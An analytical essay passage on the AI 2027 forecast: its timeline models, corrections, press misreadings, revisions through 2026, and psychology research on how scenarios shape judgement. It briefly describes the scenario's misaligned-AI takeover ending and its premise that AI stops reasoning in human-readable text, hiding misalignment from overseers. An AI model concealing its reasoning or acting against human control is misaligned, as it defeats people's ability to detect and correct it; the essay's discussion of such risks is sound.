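Some departures do affect the date, however, and a story written in small steps tends to leave out the ones that matter most. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month it probably won't happen, so a writer who picks the most likely outcome every month never includes it. Over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, though, it has a 60% chance of happening at least once. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to avoid this problem but probably hadn't gone far enough.

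A most-likely story that leaves out shocks will probably give dates that are too early. If transformative AI is two years away, a lucky breakthrough can bring it forward by at most two years, but a war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's advanced chips and delay it by several years.

### Adding up the delays

Even a story that gets the order of events right can be much too fast. For example, a story might have five steps, each with a lognormal delay that has a mode of half a year and a median of one year. A writer who gives every step its most likely length gets a total of two and a half years. If the delays are independent, the median total is a little under six and a half years, and the chance of finishing within two and a half is less than 2%.

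The writer hasn't even found the most likely total, which is a little over five years. Each step may well be quick, but it would be remarkable if all five were. One very slow step can also add years that the others can't offset, since no step can take less than zero time.

Correlation between the steps reduces the problem. If the five delays were perfectly correlated, the median total would be the sum of the five medians, or five years, and there would be a 20% chance of finishing within two and a half years. In real research the delays are presumably partly correlated, because a world in which one obstacle is easy for AI is probably a world in which others are easy too.

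The model published alongside *AI 2027* contains a chain of delays like this. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when AI will master RE-Bench, a test of realistic AI research tasks, and then list what would still separate that AI from a superhuman coder. They treat most of these gaps as lognormal and give an 80% range for each. The ranges below are Lifland's, and the other columns come from the formulas above. All figures are in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

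| Gap to close | 80% range | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling large, complex codebases | 0.5–18 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 0.8–45 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 20.7 |
| Running several linked projects | 0.5–4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Learning one company's specialised work | 0.5–6 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 1–48 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 21.7 |
| Anything the authors overlooked | 1–30 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 13.2 |
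| All six added together | | 4 | 25 | 68 |

The same six judgements add up to four months, two years or nearly six years, depending on which "best guess" the reader takes from each. The most extreme case is the gap for working without ready-made tests. Its most likely length is about two weeks, but Lifland's range implies only a 6% chance of closing it that quickly.

The authors separately simulated the model's seventh gap, the AI's ability to carry out long tasks, which has a median of 18 months. They also assumed that AI would speed up research along the way, so the delays in calendar time would be shorter than those in the table.

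### Running a model at its medians

The table also shows why running a model with every input at its median may not give the median of its simulations. The single run adds the medians and gets 25 months. A simulation draws a separate length for each gap, and this is repeated thousands of times. In many of those draws, at least one gap is very long. Unless the gaps are perfectly correlated, the median total for these six gaps is longer than 25 months.

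In a complete model, the difference could go in either direction, because other parts of the model, such as the speed-up from AI's own research, aren't simple sums. Finding the median requires running all the simulations and taking the middle result.

This caused confusion when the authors released a new model at the end of 2025 that by default displayed a run at Lifland's median settings. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several newspapers compared this run with the old 2027 mode, as if both were the same kind of prediction. It concedes that the mistake was easy to make, because the authors hadn't prominently reported either the old medians or the new mode.

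### How much the timeline model can support

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method extends a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled humans on tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time. This length is the AI's "time horizon". In early 2025, the best model METR had measured could do 15-minute coding tasks with 80% reliability, and their middle estimate was that this horizon doubled every four and a half months.

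Lifland's middle estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching that horizon takes a little over 16 doublings. The predicted arrival date then depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

| How the doubling time changes | Time to a ten-year horizon | Date, starting from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes as long as the last | 6.1 years | Spring 2031 |
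| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 3.1 years | Spring 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 14 years | 2039 |

(This is simple arithmetic on their inputs, before any allowance for AI speeding up research or for making the coder cheaper and faster.)

Lifland gave the first two curves a 45% chance each and the third 10%. On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The AI's horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, and by then it has passed whatever horizon a superhuman coder turns out to need.

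A critic who examined the model and its code argued that the model had very little empirical support. One of his main objections was that no data backed the accelerating curve. He also argued that the authors had used their own judgement to estimate when AI would master RE-Bench, instead of the curve they had fitted to past scores.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary, but argued that leaving out an important factor because nobody can measure it yet would make a forecast worse, and that their model was still the least bad one available. They also said the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would stay above 10% even without built-in acceleration.

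Lifland's argument for acceleration is mainly conceptual. He thinks an AI that can reliably complete a hundred-year project already has nearly all the skills needed for a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills. And if AI eventually beats the best humans at tasks of every length, its time horizon has to become infinite at some point. These arguments make it plausible that the curve will eventually bend upwards, but they don't establish when, and a forecast of a date depends on that timing. Lifland accepts that the curve's shape is very hard to estimate, but he has become more confident that there will be some acceleration, and by August 2026 he gave it a probability of about 90%.

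The critic also found a problem with a graph the authors had used to publicise the forecast. It showed AI's time horizon rising smoothly until the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The authors conceded that the curve didn't closely match their model's typical path, even among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives that month. They awarded him $500 for finding this and other mistakes, and in December 2025 they replaced the curve with one the model had produced.

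By then they had made other corrections. In May 2025, an update moved Lifland's medians for a superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 under one method and from 2028 to 2030 under the other. They also found that their code had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. In their example, the pace of research halfway there should have been slightly less than double but came out at triple. This error alone had moved the model's median by about nine months. The forecast now carries a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

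None of this rules out 2027. The updated models still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of that year, which is plenty to justify preparing for one. But the critique undermines the impression that a trend in the data led the authors to a particular month. Lifland says the team finished the timelines model late and used it mainly to explain their reasoning, not to set the story's dates. The story and the model are therefore a single piece of evidence, which deserves about as much weight as the considered opinion of well-informed people.

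Lifland and Jurkovic's model also left out anything that might interrupt progress, such as a pandemic, a war, serious supply problems or a deliberate slowdown. When Lifland allowed for these in April 2025, his median became 2030, two or three years later than either method had given him. FutureSearch's forecasters made a similar adjustment, from January 2032 to November 2033, according to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*.

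### Is one detailed story worth the trouble?

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote a single concrete story despite this uncertainty because they thought that claims about the future of AI were frustratingly vague, and that few people who worried about an AI takeover had worked out how one would unfold. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Writing down what happens each month exposed gaps in their thinking that a probability distribution would have hidden.

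One example is the slowdown ending. The team spent some time trying to write a version in which solving alignment takes much longer than a few months, but couldn't find international politics that would plausibly allow the delay. The published ending depends on a short pause being enough, and Lifland admits that humanity would have to get lucky in several places. This is useful to know even if the scenario's dates are wrong by a decade.

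Another is the story's assumption that in early 2027 AI stops reasoning in text that people can read. The authors concede that if the AI that automates research still thought in mostly honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A government official could act on this without deciding whether the 2027 date is right, for instance by asking companies to keep their models' reasoning readable.

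The usual objection to *AI 2027*, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls "a work of fiction" (Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*), applies to every scenario, including the ones Shell used. A more specific objection is that the story format hides how much less certain the forecast becomes over time. *AI 2027* describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and compares predicting the AI's strategy in late 2027 to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. These warnings are in boxes beside the story, which becomes more precise as the forecast becomes less certain. It has one chapter for late 2025 but a separate chapter for every month of 2027.

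One sentence under the title could have prevented much of the confusion about the date without making the story less vivid. It could have given the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and each author's median arrival date.

Their other main argument is that a concrete story lets people check later who was right. Kokotajlo has done well on this test before. In August 2021 he wrote a scenario covering the years to 2026 that anticipated AI models reasoning step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by his co-author Scott Alexander, says that a reader who missed the publication date could take it for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, and a good record on the years before AI does its own research is weaker evidence about the years after. Still, few people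 wrote anything in 2021 that is specific enough to check. The authors have also checked the new scenario, and in August 2026 they estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of its pace.

The headline date will be a much weaker test than the intermediate steps. Suppose one forecaster gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gave it 5%. If 2027 ends without it, an outcome the first had put at 70% and the second at 95%, someone who had trusted them equally should favour the second by only 58% to 42%. The intermediate steps could distinguish the forecasters sooner and more clearly, as long as both had given a probability for each step beforehand.

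## What did readers take from AI 2027?

AI 2027 probably reached far more people than most scenarios do. Rodriguez and Cox put its readership in the millions, and some readers have said publicly how they interpreted it. Their accounts can show that a particular misreading happened, and sometimes how, but not how common it was, because people who give interviews and write articles aren't typical readers. They also can't show whether another format would have worked better, since nobody gave a similar group the same forecast as a table of probabilities.

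### Readers in Washington

The best-documented reader in government is Vice President JD Vance. Six weeks after the scenario came out, the columnist Ross Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. The newspaper also used the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". A few days later, Douthat met Vance in Rome for *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*. *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes Vance as saying he had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", though he hadn't listened to the podcast.

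Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance treated a pause as possible but worried that it would hurt America in an arms race with China. So a very senior official had read the scenario and had both of its main themes in mind. He may not have got them from AI 2027, because Washington had been treating new technologies as a contest with China for about a decade. He didn't mention a date in that exchange, so we can't tell from it whether he took the 2027 date literally.

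Another official, the senior White House policy adviser Sriram Krishnan, apparently understood the scenario's most likely year as something close to a promise, though the evidence is secondhand. In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on social media that events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus announced that the scenario had been "officially postponed" and reported that Krishnan was angry at having been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods".

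Marcus then made the opposite mistake by declaring that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". A median of around 2030 still leaves a substantial chance of earlier dates, including some before that term ends. Marcus could hold his own lower estimate of that chance, but Kokotajlo's announcement didn't support it.

### The "delayed" doomsday of January 2026

After the AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of December 2025, several newspapers reported that the group had put off the end of the world. The authors replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* with three complaints:

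- The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027.
- The Guardian, The Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old most likely year with the new model's output at median settings.
- The same four had presented that output as Kokotajlo's view, although the settings were Lifland's.

The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Daily Mirror said an expert had revealed "exactly how long is left".

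The complaint against the business magazine Inc. is justified. Its article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) said Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, that happens more than three years later, and in only one of the two endings. The article also gave 2034 as his new forecast for superintelligence, apparently taking the figure from the run that used Lifland's settings.

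The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* was more careful. It correctly described 2027 as the "most likely year" and human extinction as one possible outcome, and it quoted Kokotajlo saying that his forecasts had been later than 2027 from the start. But it compared 2027 with the model's 2034 as if the forecast had moved from one to the other, so the authors' second complaint is fair. Their third is much weaker here, because The Independent attributed 2034 to the group's model and separately reported Kokotajlo's own estimate as "around 2030".

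The Independent's headline has a worse problem, which the authors didn't raise. It reads as though an expert had warned "in 'doom timeline'" that AI could be humanity's last technology. The expert, Oxford AI safety researcher Fazl Barez, told the newspaper that he disagreed with the project's timeline. He had said AI could be the last technology if nobody works out how to make it safe. He is a rare documented case of a reader who rejected the date but still thought the scenario prompted useful discussion of the risks.

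The Independent's bullet-point summary of its article was even less accurate. It presented 2027 as the date by which the project "initially predicted" that AI could become superintelligent, rather than as the most likely year. The trade publication Capacity, in *former openai researcher pushes back agi timeline*, called 2027 a "central estimate", which most readers would take to mean a median or an average.

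The confusion made the change look much larger than it was. Lifland counts a bare year as its midpoint. By that convention, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Anyone comparing 2027 with 2034 would have seen a delay of seven years. The newspapers were writing about superintelligence, a later milestone than AGI, but this was true of both dates. The Independent mentioned "about a three-year delay" in the same sentence as the 2034 date, without explaining how both could be true.

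The authors deserve part of the blame because, as they admitted, their medians were hard to find. There were signs of doubt from the beginning, when Astral Codex Ten subtitled its launch announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". By the time the January articles appeared, the scenario's front page had also carried the note about modes and medians for more than a month. But the note gave none of the authors' median years, which a journalist on a deadline needed. It only linked to a web page about right-skewed histograms.

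After the articles came out, the authors changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. This prevents readers from mistaking Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's, but they can still mistake a single run for a forecast.

### Where the authors' medians went

The newspapers described a delay because they looked at only nine months of a much longer record. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, by Lifland's reconstruction, and 2050 in early 2020. By the end of 2022 it was 2027. Lifland's own median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in 2022, 2038 at the start of 2024 and 2032 by that December. Both men had moved their forecasts earlier by decades, and the delay of 2025 reversed only a small part of that shift.

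It also didn't last long. The table below starts with the publication of AI 2027. "AGI" here means expert-level AI, and an "automated coder" is AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
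| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (had been late 2029) | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone changes twice in the table, so the difference between the first and last dates doesn't show how far the forecast moved. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher some time before it has AI that beats experts at everything else. Even so, the forecasts clearly moved later throughout 2025, then earlier throughout 2026.

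The April revision came partly from data and partly from judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's revised measurements and the results of newly tested models, which persuaded Kokotajlo that the length of task AI can handle was doubling every four months, not every five and a half as he had assumed. He also lowered his requirement for an automated coder from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. At the faster doubling rate, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. Another forecaster could accept the same measurements and reasonably keep the three-year requirement.

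### "2027 after all"

The largest revision followed a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one.)

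Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded on 10 November that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up AI research as much as AI 2027 had predicted for five months later. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI development much. They gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The top of that range implies an earlier median than either Kokotajlo or Lifland had when they published AI 2027.

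This reversed the picture from August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* still found events running behind the scenario, with the speed-up from AI among the measures lagging furthest. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to acceleration like that of the following months, according to Zvi's November survey of the reactions, *Quickly, There's No Time*.

The evidence for the reversal is also hard for outsiders to check. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure from the public report, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR says readers must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

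In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data on the work its AI does, in which the length of task the AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than in AI 2027 or in extrapolations of METR's chart. He makes little or no use of Anthropic's data, because the company hasn't published enough. Naam and METR could both be right about the companies they examined, and a benchmark score can double while messy work improves slowly. Zvi thinks the AI 2027 team has moved in the right direction, but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are starting to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

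Newspapers have continued to turn ranges into dates. In October 2026 the Turkish daily Sözcü, in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, reported Kokotajlo's view that superintelligence had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2029. The headline said that "it" would begin in 2028. The closest match in the article is a wave of mass unemployment starting sometime between 2028 and 2030.

*Изтекло писмо за ИИ*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, covered a leaked letter by the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. According to the article, he expected AGI between the middle of 2027 and the end of 2028 if there were no serious technical or regulatory obstacles. In the headline, this became superintelligence by 2028, without the condition.

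The Independent, Sözcü and Vesti.bg all published headlines or summaries that were less accurate than the articles themselves. These are only a handful of articles, and many careful ones may exist. A forecaster who wants news coverage to include a probability should probably put it in the title, because an editor can easily cut a caveat further down.

### Does a missed date discredit the warning?

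People who warn about AI have a reason to avoid naming a year, because the public may conclude that the danger was imaginary if that year passes without a catastrophe. AI 2027 began to draw this reaction more than a year before 2027. By November 2025, Marcus was arguing that governments and investors had organised themselves around a myth, and he treated Kokotajlo's revision as a confession.

The following autumn, the authors returned to 2027 and cited an investigation inside a leading AI company, which is much better evidence than they had in April 2025. An official who had dismissed them in the meantime would have been less inclined to listen when their evidence was strongest. It is unknown whether any official did this. Nobody seems to have measured trust in the authors before and after the January articles, and Krishnan's anger, even if Marcus described it correctly, doesn't show that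 he decided to ignore them.

The authors answer that they never confidently predicted any particular year. They claimed that superintelligence might come soon and that people should prepare for that possibility. They publish their revisions regularly, and they subtitled the April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The record supports their answer, and changing their median makes them harder to quote but much more worth listening to. But the answer doesn't help much with people who see only the title, and the November post's title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

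The original title named only the most likely year, but in November 2026 the authors said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If none does, critics will be able to quote that statement against them more fairly than they could the title, unless companies or governments have deliberately slowed AI down, since the forecast assumes they won't. That condition is sensible, but it could lead to an ugly argument in 2028 about whether a half-hearted pause was large enough to excuse the miss.

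Zvi advises against trusting any plan that depends on the crucial events happening in 2027, or on them not happening then. People who present AI policy to the public could apply the same test to their warnings. The warning "this could happen as early as 2027, and we aren't ready" would still be true in 2028 if nothing had happened, unlike "this will happen in 2027".

### Does a story about a race encourage one?

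Some critics worry more that readers will act on AI 2027 in the wrong way than that they will dismiss it. SE Gyges argues that people generally take the scenario as a recommendation, whatever its authors intended, and as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI. Vance's answer to Douthat is the main example. These critics fear that American officials will read about a Chinese rival two months behind and hurry, that Chinese officials will see this and hurry too, and that the race in the story will become real partly because people believed it.

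Marcus called such scenarios "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors who think AGI is imminent will pay a great deal for a share of it. He also argued that the White House took its view of AI from podcasts that promoted AI 2027, and that many of the essay's talking points turned up in Washington.

Both mechanisms are plausible, but there is little evidence for either. Similar talking points could have a common source, since the heads of the largest AI companies were also predicting AGI within five years when AI 2027 came out. Vance's answer can also be read in AI 2027's favor, because it showed a vice president willing to discuss pausing AI in case it escaped human control. If the essay helped bring that about, it did some good. To show that the scenario encouraged a race, a critic would need to identify an official or investor who changed a decision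 after reading it, and neither Marcus nor SE Gyges does.

AI 2027 predicted that by mid-2026 China would have merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority. In August 2026 its authors judged that this had not happened. This is weak evidence that the scenario won't provoke a race, because Chinese leaders may never have read it and could still take both steps later.

Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated the objection. The scenario's front page describes it as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and gives predictive accuracy as the goal. They also invited readers to argue with the scenario and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Almost everyone dies in the race ending, so a reader who concludes that America should race has missed a major part of the scenario.

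Still, the misreading is partly *AI 2027*'s fault. When the committee in the story decides whether to stop using a dangerous model, the strongest argument against stopping is that China will catch up. Vance raised the same difficulty, and *AI 2027* gave him little help with it because neither of its endings includes a long pause. In *AI 2040*, the same team's 2026 scenario, the United States and China instead strike a deal that each can verify the other is keeping.

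## Does imagining scenarios improve or distort judgement?

To measure how much AI 2027 changed its readers' beliefs, we would have to compare its readers with similar people who didn't read it. Psychologists have run comparisons of this kind since the 1970s, using elections, football and diplomatic crises instead of AI. They usually find that people who have imagined an outcome think it more likely. This makes their judgement worse if their first estimate was about right, but better if they had been overlooking a real possibility. Far fewer experiments have studied scenario planning itself, and most measure something other than accuracy.

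### Picturing one outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did. Carter won, so their expectations were closer to the truth, but only because they happened to be assigned the outcome that occurred.

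In a second experiment, with 93 undergraduates, some imagined a good season for a champion college football team and others imagined a bad one. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game. But the two groups' predictions of the team's record didn't differ, so the effect doesn't extend to every related prediction.

Some students in both experiments also had to explain the result they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event made it seem more likely because it led people to form causal connections. Carroll suggests a simpler explanation, that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can picture it (the availability heuristic). If that is right, a vivid scenario could affect readers who never examine its reasoning.

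Comparing two groups that both imagined something can't show which group's judgement changed. Other experiments included a control group that wasn't asked to imagine anything, and Hirt reports that participants who imagine or explain an outcome consistently rate it as more likely than control participants do. Reynolds lists five more studies whose findings agree with Carroll's. In one, Gregory and colleagues asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested. This strengthened participants' belief that the event could happen to them and influenced their later behaviour.

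Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed these experiments and proposed that to imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes which facts they look for and how they interpret them, and they don't give the alternatives the same treatment.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2028 and then learns that companies are spending enormous sums on data centres. She thinks such spending would have an 80% chance of happening if the AI really were that close. She also thinks it would have an 80% chance if investors were merely overexcited. By Bayes' rule, the probability of arrival by 2028 is now:

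(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.2

The spending shouldn't change her estimate, because she thinks it is 80% likely whether or not transformative AI arrives in 2028. But while she is imagining a 2028 arrival, she considers only how likely the spending is in that case, so it feels like strong confirmation. If she had thought the spending only 40% likely without a 2028 arrival, her estimate should have risen from 20% to 33%. So imagining an outcome can lead to a justified increase, provided she also asks what she would expect to see if it weren't coming.

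### Adding a cause

Scenarios can also raise probability estimates by supplying causes. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 245 Canadian undergraduates and on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Half of each group estimated the chance that an event would happen in 1983. The other half estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric mean of each half's answers.

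| Event in 1983 | Who judged it | Event alone | Added cause | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

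Every row should show the opposite, or no difference, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. Many of the forecasters had used scenarios in their own work but still made this error.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. The forecasters' largest difference was a little over threefold, which is less than one step on their nine-point scale, where the options jumped from 0.1% to 0.5%. It would be unwise to conclude from this that a good story could turn a 20% forecast into a 60% one. Each forecaster also saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. But readers of a published scenario are in the same position, because they see the detailed story and nobody asks them about the event alone.

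The fallacy shows that the two sets of answers are inconsistent, but not which set is wrong. The students who read about the earthquake may have estimated too high, or the others may have forgotten that earthquakes can cause floods and estimated too low. In the second case, the scenario helped by bringing a neglected cause to mind, and anyone who had seen both versions should have raised their estimate for floods in general to at least their estimate for a flood caused by an earthquake. Only a record of how often such events happen could show which set of answers was wrong.

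In another of their experiments, 171 students read about a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction and ranked how likely a police investigation was to reach various conclusions about him. Only 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50% did when the killing was described as a way to stop the employee talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to make an act seem more likely when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted. Good scenario writers look for causes that meet these conditions.

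Small changes to a question can prevent much of the error. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When students first estimated how many men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. When the question asked about 100 men instead of percentages, it was 25%, and with both changes it was 11%. A forecaster could similarly ask, "In how many of 100 possible futures does this happen?" This may work less well for stories, because other remedies, including bets, did little to reduce the error in a problem about a woman's character and career.

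Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so their results can't show how common the errors are elsewhere. Costello and Watts (2017) write in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* that studies have reliably found the conjunction fallacy for at least 40 years, but that its frequency ranges from very rare to 80% or more, depending on the events.

### When the parts exceed the whole

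If imagining one future makes it seem more likely, imagining several in turn can make them all seem more likely. For example, a planner might divide the possible arrival dates of transformative AI into four periods, read a scenario for each and revise her estimate after each one.

| Arrival | Before reading | After reading | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 20% | 35% | 25% |
| 2029–2032 | 30% | 40% | 29% |
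| 2033–2045 | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| Later or never | 25% | 30% | 21% |
| Total | 100% | 140% | 100% |

Each increase could seem reasonable by itself, but exactly one of the four must happen, so the total can't be 140%. Dividing every figure by 1.4 brings the total back to 100% but leaves the relative sizes unchanged. The chance of arrival by 2028 is still five points higher than before, perhaps only because that scenario was the most vivid. If the planner had read just that one and never revisited the other three periods, she would have had no total from which to notice the error.

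In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports that after political experts worked through detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave to the separate possibilities added up to more than 100%. The experts he calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, were more prone to this error than the hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. This is a problem for scenario planning because the foxes were the better forecasters to begin with. Scenario exercises may make a stubborn expert more open-minded but confuse one who was already considering several possibilities.

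### Using one bias against another

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, argues that planners can use one bias to partly offset another. People tend to be overconfident, so the ranges they give for uncertain quantities are too narrow. If detailed stories make extreme outcomes seem likelier than they are, people who have worked with such stories should give wider ranges.

Suppose a manager is almost sure that next year's profit margin will be between 8% and 12%. She writes one story in which a competitor collapses and another in which a price war breaks out. Both now seem quite possible to her, so she widens her range to between 4% and 16%. If her first range was much too narrow, the second is better, even if she has exaggerated the chance of a price war.

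In Schoemaker's own experiments, MBA students chose strategic issues and gave ranges for related figures, such as profit margin or market share. Their ranges did widen after they used scenarios. But the experiments had no control group, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). Some students might have widened their ranges simply because they were asked to think again.

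Wider ranges aren't necessarily more accurate. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 90% of her 90% ranges contain the true answer, so her ranges can be too wide as well as too narrow. There is no reason to expect a story to exaggerate by the amount needed to correct her overconfidence.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) seem to have found the opposite. Their psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades, and those who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the control group might explain the difference, or that Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects. The results may also differ because one experiment measured the width of ranges and the other measured confidence in a single figure. A student who reads a plausible story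 about Chicago could feel that she understands the city better and still accept that its murder rate might rise or fall.

Researchers also disagree about whether Schoemaker's explanation is right. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) say they failed to reproduce his findings in a similar experiment, and they count the study by Phadnis and colleagues as further evidence against him. Schoemaker objected to their use of that study. In a reply with the same main title, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) accept that his 1993 paper never directly tested whether the conjunction fallacy was the cause, but maintain that the evidence is accumulating against that explanation. Their own results were still under review at the time.

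Schoemaker has a point about the other study. Its participants didn't write any narratives, although Derbyshire and colleagues treat it as a fair test because writing narratives, the supposed source of the effect, was still part of the process. The participants read a finished scenario, watched a video of it, and then rated their confidence in yes-or-no recommendations, not the width of a range. The study is much more useful as evidence about experts' advice.

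### Experts with real investments to judge

Phadnis and colleagues ran their experiments in workshops at three American transport agencies, which wanted advice on investments in highways, ports and railways for the next 30 years. The organisers invited people who knew the region, including company heads, transport executives and government planners. A few days before each workshop, the participants said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were.

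Each expert then read one scenario and discussed it with a group that had read the same one. They divided 100 points among the investments by how useful each would be in that future, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and answered the original questions again. Everyone then saw all the scenarios, compared the groups' verdicts and answered a final time.

The exercise didn't make the experts more or less confident overall. At a state transport department, 55% of the 343 judgements changed between the first and last questionnaires, but the number marked "highly certain" went from 158 to 157. At an ocean port, 69% of 285 judgements changed, but average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%.

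More than half of the experts' judgements changed, but we can't tell how many of those changes the scenarios caused. There was no control group here either, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. People who answer 15 similar questions twice within a week will probably change some answers anyway, especially if they have to choose among seven levels of confidence, as the experts did at the port. The state department's questionnaire had only four levels, which may be why fewer judgements changed there.

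The direction of the changes is better evidence. At the port, after reading one scenario, experts changed 62 judgements about investments that their group had found useful in it, and 63% of these became more favourable. Of the 70 changed judgements about investments the group had found wasteful, only 31% did. (The comparison flatters the scenarios a little, since the experts had just cast the votes that decided which investments counted as useful.)

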